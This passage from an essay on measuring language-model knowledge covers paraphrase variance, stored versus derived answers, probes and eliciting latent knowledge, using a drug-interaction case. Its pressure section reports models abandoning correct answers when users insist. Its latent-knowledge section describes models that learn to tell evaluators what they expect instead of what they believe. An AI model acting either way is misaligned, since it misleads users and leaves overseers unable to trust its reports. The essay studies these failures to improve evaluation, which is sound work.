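So 200 replies are worth about 19 independent ones, and the evaluator can say only that the model predicts the interaction between 14% and 56% of the time. Even this range is slightly too narrow, because ten wordings are too few for the factor of 1.96. The more suitable factor of 2.26 gives a margin of about 25 points.

More samples would hardly help. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of an average over $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts at each. If wordings take the place of tasks, it becomes

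$$
\text{Var} = \frac{1}{M}\left(\text{variance between wordings}+\frac{\text{variance within wordings}}{N}\right)
$$

Extra samples shrink only the last term. With a correlation of 0.5, the two variances are equal (about 0.114 each), and the evaluator can compare ways of spending her budget:

| Wordings | Samples of each | Replies | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 21 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 21 points |
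| 20 | 10 | 200 | 16 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 11 points |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 8 points |

This calculation treats the wordings as a random sample of all the ways people might ask. A hundred near-copies of one sentence would give a much less precise result than the table suggests. Milletarì and Kundu similarly point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If the evaluator wants to describe only the ten wordings she wrote, however, more samples of each do make her estimate more precise. She should state in her report whether her estimate covers only those ten wordings or all the ways people might ask.

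This underestimate of the margin also occurs in published tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated standard errors for Anthropic models on tests that contain groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the corrected error was three times the naive one, about the same ratio as in the drug case. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, it was 1.9 times the naive one.

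Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model correctly answers every question where that chance is above one half and gets the rest wrong. This removes the randomness within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. In the drug case, a wording that works 60% of the time would seem to work every time, and one that works 40% of the time would seem never to work.

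### Paraphrase tests on real models

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues showed that the language models of the time often gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased factual questions. Later models are more consistent but still have this problem. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) added up to five paraphrases to each benchmark question and found that the number of different answers was still growing when the fifth was added.

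In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, with sampling switched off. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five points between the original questions and the paraphrases. But for up to 23% of the questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases gave conflicting results. Models also often got at least one paraphrase right after failing the original, which the researchers took as a sign that the knowledge was present. That may be so, but counting a success on any one paraphrase is pass@k with wordings in place of samples, and each extra attempt likewise makes a lucky guess more likely.

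In October, Faghih and colleagues compared rewording with resampling. Four models answered 402 questions in seven wordings each, with five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it was more common for one reply to be right and another wrong when the two came from different wordings than when they came from the same wording. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. These figures imply a within-wording correlation of about 0.6, so the 0.5 in the drug case is realistic. That value may not hold for other models or higher temperatures, where sampling may add more variation.

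Trying five different wordings once each, instead of sampling one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. The last pattern in the drug table, in which only four of the ten wordings ever work, shows why. Five samples of one randomly chosen wording include a correct answer about 40% of the time, compared with about 95% for five different wordings. But the five samples of one wording are all correct 30% of the time, while five different wordings never are. An evaluator who resamples a single prompt will therefore underestimate what a persistent user can get from the model and overestimate how dependable it is.

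The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy across five wordings of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama-3 was 10 points ahead when a question counted only if the model got it right in all five wordings, and 9.3 points behind when one was enough. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two measures gave opposite rankings in 53%. Thinking didn't always make models more stable. In the Qwen3 models, it lowered MMLU accuracy by 3 points on average, but lowered the share of questions that a model got right in every wording by 10.9 points.

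Paraphrase tests require paraphrases that have the same meaning. Faghih and colleagues had one model write them, discarded those that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, and had other models check the meaning of the rest. Human annotators agreed with the outcome for 97–98% of the pairs they checked. Small changes in wording can alter the task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked models to confirm what a user had just said he believed. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones, and with "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower for true claims. These phrases differ in meaning, so the result isn't evidence of instability under paraphrase. Similarly, in the drug case, "I think A and B are fine together, what should I watch for?" belongs with the challenges,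 not among the ten wordings.

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models. They measured how far a model's activations just before the answer moved when a question's wording, format, context or language changed, relative to the typical distance between different facts. Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly in their original form, it got 83.8% of those with stable activations right after a type of change that the measure had not used, compared with 66.3% of the others. Larger models weren't always more stable. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter version (0.811 compared with 0.784) but had a lower stability score (0.480 compared with 0.545). The measure can't replace rewording the question, because it needs access to the model's activations and even the more stable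 answers failed about one time in six.

One possible cause is that models don't store a single record of a fact for use in every task. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that during training, a fact learned on one task often failed to appear on others, and that tasks relied on different sets of parameters for the same fact. If this holds generally, rewording a question may be a milder test of stability than changing the task, for example from answering a question to filling in a form.

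### An apparent conflict over phrasing

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing. This does not necessarily contradict the points above, because they compared overall results for their two wordings, and these can match even if many individual facts pass in only one of them.

The July results fit this explanation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, every model's average accuracy over all wordings was between 2.4 points lower and 0.1 points higher than its accuracy on the original wording. Individual models still often changed their answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by only 2 points, but its reply to the original wording disagreed with the majority of its replies to all wordings on 22% of the questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models did worse on average with the paraphrases, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Phrasing therefore mattered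 on GSM8K, but this doesn't contradict Calderon and colleagues, who tested only facts.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models statements that contradicted what the models had memorised, such as a false capital for a country. Rephrasing the question could change a model's reliance on its memory by up to 80 percentage points. A change of wording that has little effect when the prompt contains no misleading text may therefore matter a great deal when the prompt contains a mistake.

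The findings would really conflict if switching between Calderon and colleagues' two wordings changed the verdict on individual facts no more often than taking a second batch of replies to the same wording. They took eight replies to every question, so their data may be enough to check this. An evaluator can run the same check on the drug question by testing whether the counts for her ten wordings differ more than would be expected by chance. If every wording had a true rate of 35%, about 95% of the counts would lie between 3 and 11 out of 20, and counts of 19 and 0 would be very unlikely.

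### Earlier conversation and pressure

So far, each question has opened a new conversation, but real users ask follow-up questions, make mistakes and argue. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (November 2026), Dutta, Patil and Bajaj studied what happens to a model's knowledge of a fact when the user insists on a wrong answer. They started from 1,500 factual questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in two wordings. The user then proposed one plausible false answer over four turns, first contradicting the model, then asserting the answer confidently, insisting on it, and finally appealing to an authority. As soon as the model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and ran several independent follow-ups, which included asking the question again in the same conversation and asking it in a new one.

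Llama 3.2 3B, for example, correctly answered "Sarajevo" to both wordings of a question about where Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated. Under pressure, it switched to Belgrade. When asked again in the same conversation, it mentioned Sarajevo but didn't give it as a definite answer. In a new conversation, it confidently answered "Sarajevo".

| Model | Adopted the false answer | Right when asked again | Right in a new conversation |
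|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 300 of 313 | 24 of 300 | 267 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62 of 67 | 62 of 62 | 54 of 62 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 159 of 287 | 143 of 159 | 151 of 159 |
| Six larger hosted models together | 87 of 862 | 79 of 87 | 75 of 87 |

Llama and the DeepSeek model gave in almost equally often, but the DeepSeek model always returned to the right answer in the same conversation, while Llama usually did not. Counting only reversals would miss this difference. The eight small models that the researchers ran themselves gave in on 52–96% of eligible questions. The hosted models, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters, gave in on 4–22%. None of the models tested is among today's strongest, which may give in less often.

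The questions in the two continuations differed in wording as well as in history, so Dutta and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same final question and random seed. Across 46 saved conversations, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer 16 times with the full history, 42 times when the history held only the original question and a neutral reply, and 41 times in a new conversation. This is good evidence that the argument interfered with an answer the model could still give, much as panic did for the examinee Kate. The effect was not significant for the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test. The result was also sensitive to technical conditions. An earlier run with the full history had produced 7 right answers instead of 16.

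The wording of a challenge also affects how often a model gives in. The researchers had two people write 12 other challenges, and compared each with a standard contradiction in a single turn. On average, three small models gave in to the new challenges 13, 22 and 29 points less often than to the standard one. For Qwen 3.5 4B, individual challenges ranged from 22 points below the standard one to 8 points above it. An evaluator who uses the same challenge for all her questions has therefore tested only one wording, however many questions she asks.

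A model should change its answer when it is wrong, so not every change is a failure. In a separate test with 115 saved conversations, three small models accepted an unsupported true correction 108 times. When the user made a false correction and supplied evidence that contradicted it, the models gave the right answer only 24 times. They mostly followed the user's claim, whether or not the evidence supported it.

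Dutta and colleagues also tried a remedy: a model that had changed its answer asked itself the question twice more, in new conversations, and kept the result only if both replies agreed. This removed the two cases in 200 in which a false answer had persisted. But when the correction had been genuine, the number of right answers fell from 163 in 200 to none, so holding on to an answer is valuable only if the model also gives up wrong ones.

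In the drug case, the evaluator can let the model predict the interaction and then object in several wordings, such as that a friend takes both drugs without trouble. She should also correct the model when it has called the combination safe, and dispute its answers about drugs that don't interact. She then asks again in the same conversation and in a new one. If the right answer returns only in the new conversation, the disposition is still there, but a patient who argues with the model won't benefit from it. She should record hedges and refusals separately. Of 126 replies that Dutta and colleagues collected with the full history in place, 58 were not correct, but only 20 of those endorsed the false answer.

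### How many wordings and samples a claim needs

The numbers depend on the claim. These assume one consequence and independent wordings, and the third row also assumes a true rate near 35% and a within-wording correlation of 0.5:

| Claim | Smallest adequate test |
|---|---|
| The model gives the answer less than 1% of the time in this wording | 300 samples without a success |
| The model gives the answer in at least 90% of wordings | 29 wordings, all of which pass |
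| The model gives the answer about 35% of the time, within 10 points | 53 wordings with 5 samples each, or 66 with 2 |

To show that the model can give the answer at all, the evaluator needs only enough successes, in any wording, to beat the controls. For the claim in the second row, the evaluator has to set a pass mark for each wording in advance. If a wording passes only when all 8 samples are right, a wording that gets the right answer 90% of the time will fail more often than it passes.

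A few samples are often enough to show how a model usually responds to a wording. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, and found that a single reply matched the majority of 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts, while three replies matched it for 95%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that taking more than 20 to 50 samples did little to improve the estimated rate for a single prompt. Both studies concern safety behaviour, and factual answers may vary more or less. For creative writing, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in output to sampling alone, so comparing particular wordings using one sample of each can be misleading.

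It is better to measure how much replies vary than to assume it. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot run that measures this variation within and between questions, using 100 questions and 10 samples of each. Following Miller's rule, the evaluator then takes enough samples that the variance within questions, divided by the number of samples per question, is small compared with the variance between questions. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends sampling until the estimate reaches a precision chosen beforehand or the budget runs out. The decision to stop must depend on the precision rather than the score, because an evaluator who stops as soon as the score looks good will report scores that are too high.

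If the claim is about drug interactions in general, she needs many pairs of drugs more than many wordings of one question. Faghih and colleagues found that, on five of six benchmarks, asking half the questions in two wordings each estimated average accuracy about as well as asking all of them in one wording, which takes the same number of queries. Two wordings are far too few for a claim about a single interaction.

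### When instability is the finding

Sometimes more testing only confirms that the answer depends on the wording. *KScope* has a category for this, "conflicting correct knowledge", in which a model favours several answers, including the right one, without favouring all the possible answers equally. Faghih and colleagues point out that testing another wording can reveal an error on a question the model had always got right, but it can't erase mixed results already found.

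The evaluator should then find out what the successful wordings have in common. Suppose the three wordings that always worked all ask about "levels in the blood", and the others ask about "side effects" or "safety". That first phrase may be a hint she overlooked, so she should run the same controls on it as on the enzyme's name. If it passes them, she should give it its own row in the access table and test that row on new wordings with and without the phrase. She can then replace the figure of 35%, which didn't describe any of the wordings well, with a high rate for questions about blood levels and a low rate for the rest.

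If all ten wordings succeed about seven times in 20, there is no such condition to find. The model has a stable tendency to predict the interaction about a third of the time, so rephrasing the question won't help a patient who needs the warning.

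## Telling a stored answer from a derived one

An evaluator may show that a model predicts the drug interaction in most wordings, and that no hint revealed the answer, and still not know whether the model recalled the interaction or worked it out. The difference matters most to readers who want to predict how the model will handle untested cases.

If the training text stated that A raises the level of B, the model may have a stored answer, and the main risk is that it fails to retrieve it. People also fail to recall things they have stored. In 1966, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had school pupils memorise lists of words grouped into categories, then write down the words they remembered. Pupils who saw the category names during the test recalled more words than those who didn't. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that the second group still had many of the missing words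 in memory, and described these words as available but not accessible. A better cue can make a stored answer accessible without teaching the answer.

A derived answer can fail in more places. Suppose the model recalls the first premise with probability $p_1$, recalls the second with probability $p_2$ once it has the first, and then combines them correctly with probability $s$:

$$P(\text{right answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times s$$

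With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the model gets the interaction right about 65% of the time. If the consequence needed eight premises, each recalled with probability 0.9, the model would recall all of them 43% of the time, and it would still have to combine them.

Correcting a premise in the model should change a derived answer but may not change a stored one. Even if a developer removed every text that states a dangerous consequence from the training data, a model that had learned the premises might still derive it. A derived answer is also some evidence that the model can handle other pairs of drugs, whereas a stored one is evidence only about A and B.

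A model may have stored an answer and also be able to derive it, so evidence of either doesn't rule out the other.

### Turning thinking off

An evaluator who turns thinking off and counts every answer that disappears as derived would misclassify many stored answers, because thinking helps with recall as well as derivation. *Thinking to Recall* tested three models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B) on 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book sets, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Nearly all the questions ask for a single fact, so there is little to derive, yet thinking helped all three models. With many attempts, it nearly doubled Qwen's chance of at least one right answer on SimpleQA-Verified. The few questions in that set that need several steps or some reasoning didn't benefit more than the others, although there were too few of them for a firm comparison.

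To find out why thinking helps, the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this dummy text, 26.2% of single answers were right on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 20.6%, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, up from 45.7%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. Extra tokens probably help, whatever their content, because the network does some computation at each one and so has more room to search for the answer. On SimpleQA-Verified, longer dummy text helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then became counterproductive.

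For one question, the model had to give the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although it had only restated the question and planned a web search that it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 when dummy text of the same length replaced its thinking.

Dummy text never fully matched real thinking, so the content must matter too. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled while thinking, and removed any statement that linked an answer to the question. They gave the model this list, either in place of its thinking or as part of the prompt with thinking off. In both cases, the list worked much better than dummy text of similar length. On EntityQuestions, a list in place of the thinking did as well as the full thinking. The researchers call this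 effect factual priming. For example, the model couldn't correctly name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but it could after listing the kings in order. It also got the answer right with thinking off when the prompt supplied the list without the tenth king. The model seems to have stored this answer, just as someone who can name the eleventh letter of the alphabet only by reciting the first ten has still stored it.

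Priming can also mislead, because a model may invent the facts it recalls. The researchers had the same model check these facts using web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every checked fact in the thinking was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but remained.

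An evaluator could test whether an answer is derived by inserting a false premise into the model's thinking and checking whether the answer changes in the way the premise implies. A change alone isn't enough, because a false statement can also disrupt recall of a stored answer. If the inserted text names a different enzyme that doesn't affect B, a model deriving its answer should stop predicting the interaction. If the text names another enzyme that does clear B in the invented scenario, the model should predict the interaction again.

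So needing to think doesn't show that the model derived its answer. This agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking mostly recovers facts a model has already encoded. Improvement from dummy text doesn't show that the model recalled its answer either, because dummy text also helps with problems in which there is nothing to recall. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that rows of dots between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%.

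### Combining facts without thinking

An answer given at once, with thinking off, could still be derived if models can combine facts internally. Researchers test whether they can with two-hop questions, which need two facts joined by an entity that the question doesn't name. For example, "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires the model to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

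A right answer to this question proves little, because plenty of text mentions the song and Yoko Ono together. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models could not have read in any earlier text where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 such trios, the training also included the combined question, so that the models could learn to answer such questions. For another 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

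The models learned the separate facts almost perfectly and usually combined them when they could write out the steps. When they couldn't, they did no better than chance. They might have failed because a network runs its layers in order, so a model that stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first couldn't use it after retrieving the first. But forcing Llama to store the facts in the right order didn't help.

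Llama could answer some of the questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes say when that language first appeared. It got about 20% of such questions right, compared with almost none when both facts were invented. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two in roughly a third of the cases where it knew both. An immediate answer therefore need not be a stored one. Balesni and colleagues also warn against taking failures on invented facts as proof that models can't combine facts, because those failures may come from the artificial way the models learned them.

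More recent models do better with real facts. In October 2026, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested 15 open models with thinking off. They built questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They used a chain for a model only if the model had answered each of its facts correctly as a separate question. The main results are for models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families:

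| Facts to combine | From memory | In the prompt, with invented names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% for Kimi |
| 6 | 2–6% | 29% for Kimi, about chance for the others |

When the prompt included the facts, all three models were right at least 94% of the time for up to three facts. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they failed on at least a third of the questions that needed only two, although they knew both. Longer chains seem to add other difficulties. A model that made each connection 64% of the time, independently of the others, would still get about 26% of the four-fact chains right, since each has three connections (0.64³ ≈ 0.26).

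The results suggest that an evaluator who supplies both premises is testing a much easier ability than the one she probably cares about. Almost any current model should correctly answer "A blocks the enzyme that clears B. What follows?", so a right answer is weak evidence that the model would connect the premises from memory. The strongest closed models may well combine more facts from memory than these open ones, so she should measure this ability in the model she is reporting on.

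Supplying the facts isn't always enough either. Detkov and colleagues gave the models a random network as a list of connections. The models could name a direct neighbour of a given point 99–100% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9–40% of the time. This is harder than following a chain, because the model has to explore several paths and exclude closer points. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports failures on a much simpler task. The researchers gave three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of text, and none reliably beat guessing. The best reached about 50%, compared with 33% by chance, and mostly lost that advantage when the researchers added unrelated text.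 The models in *ImplicitHop* include far larger ones with much more training, which probably explains why they do so well on short chains.

### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

In two studies from the summer of 2026, researchers trained small models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training text. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy. The training text stated these facts separately, and for only some people it also included statements that combined them, such as one giving the birthday of a person's friend.

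The models could state up to 97% of the separate facts about people in the second group, but answered only 1–2% of the combined questions about them, which is chance level. None of nine ways of writing the extra text changed this. For people in the first group, the best mixture of formats raised accuracy to 76%. Extra text that left out the friend's name helped, but text that always named the friend didn't help by itself. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. If so, the models may have reached much of the 76% by recalling combined facts that the training text had already covered.

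In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for where the process fails. They trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 facts about invented entities and on many two-step questions, but kept 5% of the facts out of those questions. The model learned the held-out facts individually. It could use some of them as the first step of a new question, but never as the second.

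By the fifth layer, the model had usually identified the intermediate entity, the equivalent of John Lennon. To check that the answer depended on this entity, Zhang and colleagues replaced its activations with activations for the same entity from a different fact. Late in training, the model still answered correctly after this swap, whereas random noise in the same place reduced accuracy. The model had therefore completed the first step. It failed at the second because its upper layers had never learned to use the held-out facts for that step. When the model learned a single fact, its lower layers found the answer and its upper layers only had to output it.

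In a looped version of the model, the same layers run twice, so the result of the first step goes back through the layers that look up facts. This raised accuracy on questions whose second fact had been held out from near chance to 84–97%. The result supports the explanation, but looping alone doesn't always work. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used a stricter test, in which the intermediate entity had appeared in no two-step training example. A standard model and an ordinary looped one answered almost none of these questions. Two variants of a new looped design, which passes the entity to the second loop as an input token, answered them almost perfectly when trained only on answers. When the new design was trained on every token, as language models usually are, its accuracy rose and then fell.

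If these findings carry over to large models, an evaluator can't predict whether a model will connect the premises just by checking that it knows them. It may also matter whether the model has read other text that uses the same premise. A model that has read explanations of how several drugs raise the level of B by blocking its enzyme may be more likely to infer that A does the same than one that has read the premise only in a table.

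### Ruling out memorised conclusions

Invented facts are the best way to exclude stored conclusions, because the researchers know that no other text contains them. When Detkov and colleagues put facts in the prompt, they used invented names and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so that a model couldn't succeed by picking the only plausible answer. Real facts are harder to control. To test those, Detkov and colleagues dropped a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in it, or if an entity's name appeared in the name of an earlier one. But these filters can't show that the training text never gave the birth year of the director of *Jaws* in an article about the film. Some of the 37–64% may therefore be recall, and the models may have combined two remembered facts less often than that.

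An evaluator can sometimes train a commercial model on invented drugs, as Balesni and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This shows whether the model can combine such premises, but not how it reached its answer about A and B. Alternatively, she can look for real interactions that pharmacologists first described after the model's training data ends, but whose premises both appeared in earlier text. If she can't find any, she should at least search ordinary sources for the interaction between A and B. If a standard drug reference has listed it for years, the model has probably read it, and a quick answer is more likely to be recalled than derived.

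Asking the model for each premise separately also helps. If it can't state, under any condition, that A blocks the enzyme, it probably didn't derive the interaction from that premise. It may have recalled the interaction, guessed it, or used other premises.

A model can store an answer that appeared nowhere in its training text, so it need not derive that answer when the user asks for it. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts and on trivial examples that map each intermediate entity to itself. With that small addition, the models could answer two-step questions they had never seen. Even a single-layer model could do this, although it has no second layer in which to take a second step. The researchers showed that training had built a direct association from the subject to the final answer.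 For example, learning that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing would also link Russ to Showing in the parameters. Larger language models that the researchers trained further showed similar associations when they answered correctly.

Such an answer counts as stored because the parameters already hold it before anyone asks the question, even though no one ever wrote it down. If a model states an unpublished interaction, that is therefore good evidence that it didn't memorise a sentence, but weaker evidence that it reasons through the enzyme when it answers. An evaluator may be able to detect the shortcut's limits. The shortcut became less accurate as the researchers increased the number of relations per subject from one to nine, and real drugs have many more.

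### What a probe can and can't find

With access to a model's internals, researchers can look for knowledge that never reaches its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a model ranks possible answers. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to a question, and let a scoring method $S$ give each answer a score. Then

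$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which } S \text{ scores the correct answer higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model knows the fact fully if $K = 1$. $K$ depends on the scoring method. Some methods use only what is observable from outside the model, such as the probability that it generates an answer, while others use its activations. If a method that uses activations gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external method, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

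Their internal method was a probe, the kind of small classifier that Li and colleagues used to look for hidden constraints. It receives the model's activations after the model has processed a question and a proposed answer, and estimates whether the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on other questions, so that it couldn't simply learn the test answers. In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs:

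| Scoring method | Pairs in the right order | $K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability of calling the answer true when asked | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of the questions, although the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 tries.

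This is strong evidence that failing to produce an answer, even many times, doesn't show that the information is missing, but weaker evidence that the model "knows" the answer in a sense that matters to a user. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, but a user could only ensure that by already knowing the answer.

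The method has a further problem with consequences, because the probe works on activations that the model computes after reading the proposed answer. If that answer is "A raises the level of B", the model may check it against the premises on the spot. A good score could then come from recognising a stored answer or from deriving the answer in response to the question, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. This problem rarely arises with single facts, such as who makes a bus, because there is usually nothing to derive.

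A probe can also learn the task by itself. In 2019, the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting this with control tasks, in which the researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains a probe to predict it. A probe that predicts these labels well must have memorised them. An evaluator could label each drug "red" or "blue" at random and test the probe on new sentences about the same drugs. If it does nearly as well on these colours as on interactions, its success with interactions may only show that it can recognise drug names and remember which drugs often interact.

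Passing a control task makes it more likely that the probe reads something the model has represented. The model may still not use that information, because activations can contain information that no later layer acts on. The swap that Zhang and colleagues made is more informative because it changes the information and then checks the answer. In the drug case, an evaluator could replace the activations for B's enzyme with those for an unrelated enzyme. If the model then stops predicting the interaction but still answers questions that don't involve the enzyme, it was probably deriving the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, that suggests a stored answer, unless the enzyme is also represented somewhere the evaluator didn't alter.

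A negative probe result is just as hard to interpret. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the right option in multiple-choice tests before the model answered. They point out that a score no better than always choosing the most common option shows only that this type of probe couldn't read the information at that position and with that prompt, not that the information is absent. They also found different internal patterns for tests that mostly need recall and tests that mostly need reasoning. These patterns can't show whether a single answer was stored or derived, because they are average differences between whole sets of questions, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the patterns cause the answers.

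Internal readings are sometimes more useful for explaining a failure. Brauer and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3 to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of two elements. When it gave a wrong sum, they could often still read both numbers from its activations, but not the correct sum. In those cases, the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them correctly, which the wrong answer alone could not have shown.

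### Training a model to report what it knows

Instead of reading activations, a developer might train the model to report its own beliefs, including those its users can't check. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee success.

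They represent a model's beliefs as probabilities. An answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if, given what the model observes, it considers no other answer more probable:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{\text{model}}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

Suppose a pharmacist evaluates models' answers about drug interactions during training, rewarding those she considers most likely to be true. She judges every pair in the training set correctly, but would miss interactions that involve a rarely studied enzyme. One model might learn to report what it believes, while another might learn to predict what the pharmacist would say. Both get full marks in training, and they differ only on the pairs she would get wrong.

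Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the second kind if it treats all models with equally good behaviour alike. This holds even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as she would make some elsewhere. If she does make mistakes in training, and the model can learn their pattern, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances gives her answers instead of its own.

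The proof assumes that the model is optimal by the standard of its training under every change of circumstances, which no real model is. It also assumes that the model divides the world into the same variables as its developers, and that the questions are only about the values of those variables. More important, the theorem shows that, for an evaluator with perfect training feedback, training *may* produce a model that imitates her, but not how likely this is. It doesn't cover methods that favour one model over another because of what happens inside it, and Friedl and colleagues suggest researching such methods.

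In the drug case, the result means that an evaluator can't take a trained denial as proof of ignorance. A model that has learned to predict what pharmacists would say may deny an interaction that it could derive. A model's report of whether it recalled an answer or worked it out is open to the same doubt, because its developers could reward correct reports only where they already knew how the model had reached its answer.

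### Reading the results together

An evaluator without access to the parameters can compare the model's answers with thinking on and off, ask for the premises separately, and search for published statements of the consequence. These tests often leave her with a likely explanation and a specific doubt about it. The table applies only to right answers that have already passed the checks for hints and general caution.

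| Pattern of results | Best explanation | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right at once in most wordings, and common sources state the consequence | Stored answer | Whether the model could also derive it |
| Right at once, but the model can't state one of the premises under any condition | Stored answer or a lucky guess | Whether it used other premises, or has the missing one in a form it can't state |
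| Right at once, and no text from before the end of training states the consequence | Derivation without visible steps, or a direct link that training created | Which of the two, unless an internal swap of a premise changes the answer |
| Right only with thinking, and dummy text of the same length works nearly as well | The model needs more computation | Whether it uses the computation to recall or to derive |
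| Right only with thinking that states both premises, and altered premises change the answer as they should | Derived answer | Whether the premises also served as cues for a stored answer |
| Wrong without thinking, though the model states both premises separately and is right when the prompt supplies them | The model fails to connect premises that it has | Whether it also has a stored answer that didn't surface |
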